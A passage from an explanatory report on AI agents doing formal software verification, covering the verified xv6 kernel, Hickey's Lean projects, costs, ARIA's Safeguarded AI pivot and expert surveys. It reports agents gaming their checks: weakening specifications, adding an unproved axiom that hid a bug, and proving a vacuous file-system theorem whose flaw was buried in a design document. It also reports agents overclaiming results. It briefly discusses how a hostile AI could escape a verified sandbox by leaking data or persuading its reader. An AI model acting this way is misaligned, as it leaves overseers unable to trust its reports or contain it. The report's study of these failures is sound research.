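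Most of those tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test for agents, with 43 multi-module software projects and 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications within 90 minutes per project. But it finished only 27 projects, and a single unproved specification can hide a bug. The specifications it missed tended to depend on facts about the whole project, which it had to discover and prove first.

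Agents sometimes made the proof easier by changing the program. In five runs, they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. This is a small example of losing capability to make a proof easier, and the specifications allowed it because they had no speed requirement.

AI proving tools have kept improving. In August 2025, Seed-Prover scored just over 50% on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, according to Bursuc and colleagues. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports accepted proofs for all 672 problems.

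### An operating system in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, somewhat fewer than seL4's, but it does more. It runs on several cores at once, includes a file system, and has to survive power cuts. The proof covers the compiled bytes, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proof implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

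The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, a fifth of which tools generated automatically. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard formal model of the RISC-V processor design. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Even if both worked on nothing else for the 102 days, they spent less than 0.6 of a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The comparison is rough, because they could build on a mature logic and an existing processor model that the seL4 team didn't have.

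The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting several cloud machines cost extra. The subscription price probably understates the cost of the computing. The surviving records cover 235 million output tokens and 174.3 billion input tokens, nearly all of the latter cached text the model had already read. At the June 2026 list prices for GPT-5.5, the same tokens would have cost about $105,000. That is still little compared with seL4, whose 20 person-years of work would cost $3 million at $150,000 a year.

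Keeping a proof up to date now also takes little human work. Any change to xv6's source code moves addresses throughout the compiled program and breaks proofs that mention them. The researchers moved to a new version of the code 26 times. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, although one took over 12 hours.

### One person, five agents and five weeks

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) makes the strongest claims about cost. Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, spent five weeks directing five long-running Claude agents. The agents wrote a compiler with proofs about its control structures, a small program for running several tasks at once, and a chip design that includes a RISC-V processor. They also wrote over 320,000 lines of Lean mathematics, including a proof of Chen's theorem, a well-known result on prime numbers.

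In the version of the chip that Hickey first submitted for manufacture, Lean had checked the designs for only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells). Agents had written the hardware code for the other 614 without Lean-checked proofs. Lean also couldn't check the last steps from design to circuit, so Hickey used other programs that test whether two circuits are equivalent. The chip doesn't exist yet, and the manufacturer expects to deliver it in May 2027.

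The usage records cover only the last 4.86 days, after all the main theorems were finished. In that time, the agents produced 28 million output tokens and added 56,951 lines of Lean, or about 490 tokens per line. (The paper gives 376, which doesn't follow from those totals.) Hickey was engaged for at least 37 hours and 21 minutes, or 7.7 hours a day, so the work was far from automatic. He used consumer subscriptions and says the dollar cost per theorem can't be worked out from his records. A single hard theorem can take as many tokens as those 4.86 days did. Hickey cites an Anthropic result from August 2026 in which Claude used 31 million output tokens over about a day and a half to prove a new theorem, also proved in Lean, about the Riemann zeta function.

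Hickey also kept a log of errors, whose numbering reached 256 in two weeks. For example, the agents had cited outdated sources and claimed more than the measurements covered. The paper stresses that no incorrect proof entered the record, but the kernel rejects incorrect proofs by design, so this isn't evidence that the agents were careful. Hickey also withdrew an early estimate of what verification adds to costs, because repeating the measurement changed the estimate by a factor of 52.

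The paper concludes that verification at AI speed is "not only economical but essential to productivity". That may be true for an expert who can't read everything the agents write. But the project had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same work would have been cheaper without proofs.

*SaltBench*, Hickey's follow-up, does make such a comparison. Agents wrote five small software components in Rust, either in the ordinary way or with an instruction to specify and verify their code. Verification cost more on all five. The overhead in compute spending was below 1.4 for the three cheapest components and at most 2.9, and it rose with size. Hidden tests then checked the code from a larger set of runs with four models. The verified code did clearly worse in 13 comparisons and clearly better in two. Because there were only three runs per condition, Hickey draws no conclusion about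 correctness, but the result doesn't support the assumption that asking for proofs gives better programs.

Other projects have recorded costs for different kinds of work. *EconCSLib* (2026) translated research papers in economics and computation into Lean. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) took its proof tasks from existing Rust systems.

| Project | Work | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yao | 423 small programs with proofs, 60.3% solved | About $0.15 per task |
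| *VeruSAGE-Bench*, GPT-5 with a customised agent | Proofs for Rust systems, 56% solved | $0.52 per task |
| *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.5 | The same kind of task in a harder setting | $52 per task |
| *EconCSLib* | Research papers translated into Lean | About $16,400 at list prices |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | A whole operating system | Under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus cloud machines |

Some failures cost much more than the average. In one *VeruSAGE-Bench* task, Opus 4.5 used more than $500 before stopping without a solution. Managing agents better can reduce costs. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports costs up to 30.9% lower than those of the strongest rival system, on problems both could solve.

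### Proofs of the wrong statement

A program that ignores every request would satisfy the bank's specification, because it never leaves a negative balance. So would one that sets both accounts to zero. The bank could also require a valid transfer to reduce the first balance by x and raise the second by x, but the program might still create money. Suppose a customer with 100 pounds transfers 30 pounds to the same account, and the program reads both balances before changing either. It writes 70 as the sender's new balance, then overwrites it with 130 as the receiver's. The theorem about a and b is still true, but it assumes they are separate accounts.

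AI-written specifications often have faults of this kind. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their successful results by hand, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. Roughly a quarter of the "successes" therefore proved something other than what people had intended. Humans wrote some of the weak specifications. The errors in translating rules for agents, described earlier, are the same problem.

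*EconCSLib* has the same uncertainty on a larger scale. Lean has checked that its theorems follow from their assumptions, but people have checked few of the translations against the papers. The $16,400 doesn't include this human work, which the project describes as the expensive part.

Agents can also weaken a specification while they work on the proof. Early in the xv6 project, they sometimes changed what a function was supposed to do because that made the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced this by putting specifications and proofs in separate files, which made it clear which files the agents should leave alone. One agent that couldn't prove a function correct changed the kernel's code and added an unproved axiom. These changes hid a real bug that the agent hadn't detected.

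The worst case was the agents' proof that the file system survives a power cut. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its factory contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about whether users' files would survive. An agent had recorded the flaw in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They found out near the end, when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

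Some faults in specifications can be caught mechanically. In *Vero*, an agent may submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet or that several specifications contradict one another. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed, but they can't expose a specification that is consistent and wrong. Hickey's agents also restated each theorem in simpler terms, with a proof that the original implies the simpler version. A reader who understands the simpler version may miss part of the theorem, but won't believe anything stronger than what Lean has checked.

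Proving a statement about the whole system helps more. If the specification of an internal function is too weak, the final proof usually fails, so people mainly need to read the final statement. For xv6, this means reading 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and about 21,000 lines describing the processor, which is still a lot but far less than 1.6 million lines.

The description of the hardware can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their description with three RISC-V processors, one of them emulated, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, they had described the disk as carrying out requests in order, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected the description and repaired the proof.

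People disagree about how long specifications will remain a bottleneck. The LessWrong essay argues that the problem is enormous for existing software, because knowledge of what a program should do is scattered over old emails and bug reports, and some users depend on behaviour that nobody wrote down. In a reply, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala expects the problem to shrink. He would have AI redesign a whole nuclear plant around a simpler goal, such as producing electricity safely, rather than reconstruct the requirements for one of its old control programs.

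Chlipala's approach would remove many internal specifications, but somebody would still have to do the hard part of the original problem, which is defining "safely". In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for a British government research programme that has moved money into verification tools, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. The projects above support that view.

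### What verified software can do for AI safety

Limiting what an AI agent may do becomes more practical as proofs get easier to produce. In the proof-carrying contracts described earlier, a travel agent has to prove that each payment keeps the family within its budget. Requiring a proof for every action would have been impractical when people had to write them by hand. Ciliberto and colleagues now use Lean's built-in automation for routine arithmetic and an AI prover for harder cases.

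Isolation is perhaps the best use of formal verification, because its specification is short. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it". Nobody has to understand the program inside, so the same proof covers a calculator and a powerful AI. The verified xv6 has a simple sandbox of this kind. Its theorem guarantees that an unverified program can modify files only through those its parent process has already opened for it, and can't corrupt the kernel.

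The guarantee has gaps that would matter if the program were a hostile AI. It doesn't rule out leaks of information from one process to another. The program can also print anything on the screen, so it could try to persuade the person reading to let it out. The guarantee also doesn't cover physical effects that the hardware model omits, like those behind the memory-chip attacks mentioned earlier.

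Developers could also verify the software used to train and run models, for example by proving that a server loads only approved weights, that no tool call bypasses the permission check, or that an agent can't alter its own logs. These are properties of ordinary code, and the HACMS helicopter is some evidence that this kind of separation between software components can hold up under attack. None of the projects above tried to verify a full system for training or running a large model, so their costs give only a rough idea of what that would cost.

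Such proofs would establish nothing about what a model has learned. Suppose engineers prove that their software computes a neural network correctly:

> For all weights W and inputs x, the program outputs f(W, x).

Here f is the mathematical definition of the network. The theorem holds for every possible W, including the weights of a model that gives honest medical advice and those of a model that lies to its users, so no one can use it to tell the two apart. If training has produced a network that inserts security holes into other people's code, the verified program will produce the same insecure code.

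## Programme decisions and expert surveys

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out in 2024 to show that gatekeepers for AI could work in practice, through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. By May 2026 it had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained the AI and turned to verifying ordinary software. The programme is the nearest thing to a field trial of gatekeepers, so ARIA's reasons for changing course matter. Several groups have also asked experts how promising formal verification is, and got quite different results.

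### The plan of 2024 and its replacement

Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's first director. According to Ammann, the original plan was for ARIA to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This would serve a political aim by helping to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

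| Part | Plan of 2024 | Plan of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | The same with a wider scope, plus the £18 million from the machine-learning part |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop AI that uses the tools | Cancelled |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Security-critical software first, physical systems later |

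The £18 million machine-learning award was almost a third of the budget. ARIA had offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals for it. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA called off the competition. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he probably wouldn't have picked any of the applicants. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and he thought general-purpose AI would soon have most of the skills that the award was meant to produce. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

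ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for applications in physical systems but let first-round projects finish. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, replaced him as director.

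According to Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the programme changed direction because AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't easily break.

### What the change says about feasibility

ARIA stopped before anyone had built the AI that the plan called for, so the cancellation isn't evidence that gatekeepers fail. The first reason for the cancellation is, if anything, encouraging. Dalrymple was betting that specialised training would be unnecessary, and that seems right for writing proofs, since general-purpose agents have verified the xv6 operating system. But a gatekeeper for a power grid also needs an accurate model of the grid, which a proof checker can't supply. ARIA also cancelled the second round of physical applications,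 which was its best chance to find out how hard such models are to build.

The second reason is political and would apply even if the technology worked perfectly. According to Ammann's programme page, ARIA started from the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which events have since proved false. ARIA has in effect conceded, for now, the earlier objection that a gatekeeper can't restrain other people's AI.

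Both reasons come from ARIA, and a funder has an interest in presenting a change of plan as a response to events. Still, the choice of cybersecurity makes sense on other grounds. Dalrymple points out that information technology gives faster feedback than physical industry. HACMS, the helicopter project, had also set a precedent, and its leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. These connections used to run on dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

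According to Ammann's funding page, teams funded under the new rules work in eight-week cycles to build software that is good enough to deploy, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties and a clear statement of the threats and assumptions. A separate team then attacks each system, which should expose some of the errors that a proof can't.

One funded project, Keystone, concerns the software that runs language models for customers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project's goal as machine-checked guarantees for this software, because a flaw could let an attacker shut down the service or let one customer's queries interfere with another's on the same graphics chip. The project involves Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university.

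ARIA hasn't given up the larger ambition. Its theorists are still working on a common language for world models that can combine continuous physics, software and neural networks, and can represent uncertainty whether or not the probabilities are known. Ammann compares the hoped-for result to the relational model, the 1970 theory that became the basis for most databases. The programme ends in late 2027, and the thesis leaves open how much useful work AI agents can do if they turn out to be unreliable or badly aligned. ARIA takes an optimistic view in its funding call, writing that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", which is true of proofs but not of specifications.

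### What 53 specialists thought

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. They mainly chose people whose papers they had cited as examples of work in each area. Only 53 took part, about one in ten, between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent picked one or more of 20 broad categories that matched their expertise. They then rated the areas in it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

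- *Importance*: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

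| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 | 9 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 | 12 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 | 11 |
| Causal incentives | 2.90 | 2.90 | 8.41 | 71 | 10 |
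| Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 | 72 | 10–11 |

On average, the raters almost agreed that formal verification is important and were neutral about whether $10 million would advance it much. These ratings don't measure what a decade of work might achieve, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their survey's wording puts long-term research at a disadvantage. On importance alone, formal verification would still rank only 43rd.

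The raters disagreed about verifiable architectures more than about any other area. Only two sets of answers from 12 people match the published mean and variance of the importance ratings. In both, seven or eight people gave the area a 5, and three or four gave it a 1 or a 2. The average of 3.92 is therefore a poor summary, because most raters thought this work was vital and most of the others thought it hardly mattered.

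With so few raters, the ranks are very uncertain. If those 12 people were a random sample of experts, the 95% range for the true average would be about 2.9 to 4.9. An average of 2.9 would put verifiable architectures level with causal incentives on importance, and 4.9 would put them near the top of the survey. Averages of very few ratings also tend to be extreme. The top three and bottom three areas each had only three or four ratings per statement, so formal verification may be in the middle partly because more people rated it.

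A bigger survey would reduce that problem but not the bias from people choosing whether to reply. Suppose 40% of the invited researchers think an area is promising, and they are twice as likely to answer as the rest. They will then make up 57% of the replies, whether the survey collects 50 replies or 5,000.

Specialists know best what is difficult in their own field, but they also chose to work in it, presumably because they thought it worthwhile. O'Brien and colleagues told them that the results would guide funders, which gave them a reason to score their own field generously. This makes the low scores for causal incentives more striking, although raters needed expertise only in the broad category, not in causal incentives. Different people rated different categories, so some of the gap between formal verification and agent monitoring may come from one group being stricter than the other.

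The survey also had too few ratings to rank the areas where verification has worked best, which are robotics, safe reinforcement learning outside language models, and the robustness of vision systems (including the certified training of image classifiers). It closed before AI agents could verify an operating system, so the same respondents might give a higher tractability score today.

### Leaders, workshops and a consensus

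Security specialists place formal verification higher. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society and refined the results at a workshop, with more than 20 people taking part in all. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. The agenda describes this as building provable mechanisms that prevent particular dangerous actions, such as an AI copying data out of a secure system without permission. A deterrence strategy against foreign theft and sabotage ranked first, and permission frameworks for agents ranked third. A shared library of security tools and guidance scored highest for cost-effectiveness, and formal verification was not in the top six.

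The ninth-place and 54th-place rankings contradict each other less than they seem to. Security properties often have short specifications, while "formal verification of AI systems" could mean proving almost anything about a network. The security leaders also had different jobs from the other group and compared verification with a different list of alternatives.

Gekker and colleagues disclose several conflicts of interest. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests of AI systems and helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for such tests ranked second in cost-effectiveness. Another co-founded Watertight AI, whose products are closely related to the recommendation on formal verification. RAND, the American research organisation where several of the others work, had independent reviewers look for bias with these interests in mind. That makes deliberate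 distortion less likely, but it can't correct for bias that comes from who took part.

RAND also published *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* in June 2026, drawing on 23 experts. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a page for public discussion of the report, its question is whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Keystone is trying to answer this question by building something, and it is a much easier question than whether anyone can verify a model's behaviour. The experts' reasons are more useful than a count of their votes, because if 23 experts split evenly on a point, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, even if they were a random sample.

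The 2026 Singapore Consensus has far more contributors, over 100 from 13 countries, but it isn't a survey and doesn't score or rank the research areas. Casper, Mindermann and their co-writers drew it up after a two-day meeting in May. Verification has its own section but isn't among the three priorities the group calls critical after the past year: the growth of misuse, the safety of models with public weights, and ways to test and control AI that resists oversight. Three of the 14 steering committee members, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI framework, so a lack of advocates can't explain the omission. Like ARIA, the group gave more weight to societal resilience this year, because recent incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

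### A forecast with a date

Unlike a survey rating, a dated forecast can turn out to be wrong. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving forecast that compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips would be verified by 2027. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, less than a month remains for this to happen.

Verification is furthest along for compilers. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has existed since 2009, though GCC and LLVM, which build most of the world's software, are far larger. For chips, the best new evidence in the projects described earlier is Hickey's small design, which Lean had only partly checked when he first submitted it for manufacture. Hickey does not claim that other researchers could get the same results with his methods, and a major processor is vastly more complicated.

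The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified 6,657 lines in 102 days. At that rate, one team would need almost 1,700 years to verify the whole kernel. Two thousand teams could in theory finish within a year, but their proofs would have to fit together, and Linux changes every day. "Verified" could also mean something weaker than full correctness, such as a proof that the kernel never misuses memory, which would take much less work.

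A project linked to RAND's CAST centre is starting with about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel, or 0.003% of the total. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the target as the WireGuard handshake, which sets up the keys for an encrypted connection. The team wants to prove that this code follows the protocol and is memory safe, and to do so faster than would be feasible by hand. If the team fails, it plans to publish exactly where the tools, the methods or the AI fell short.
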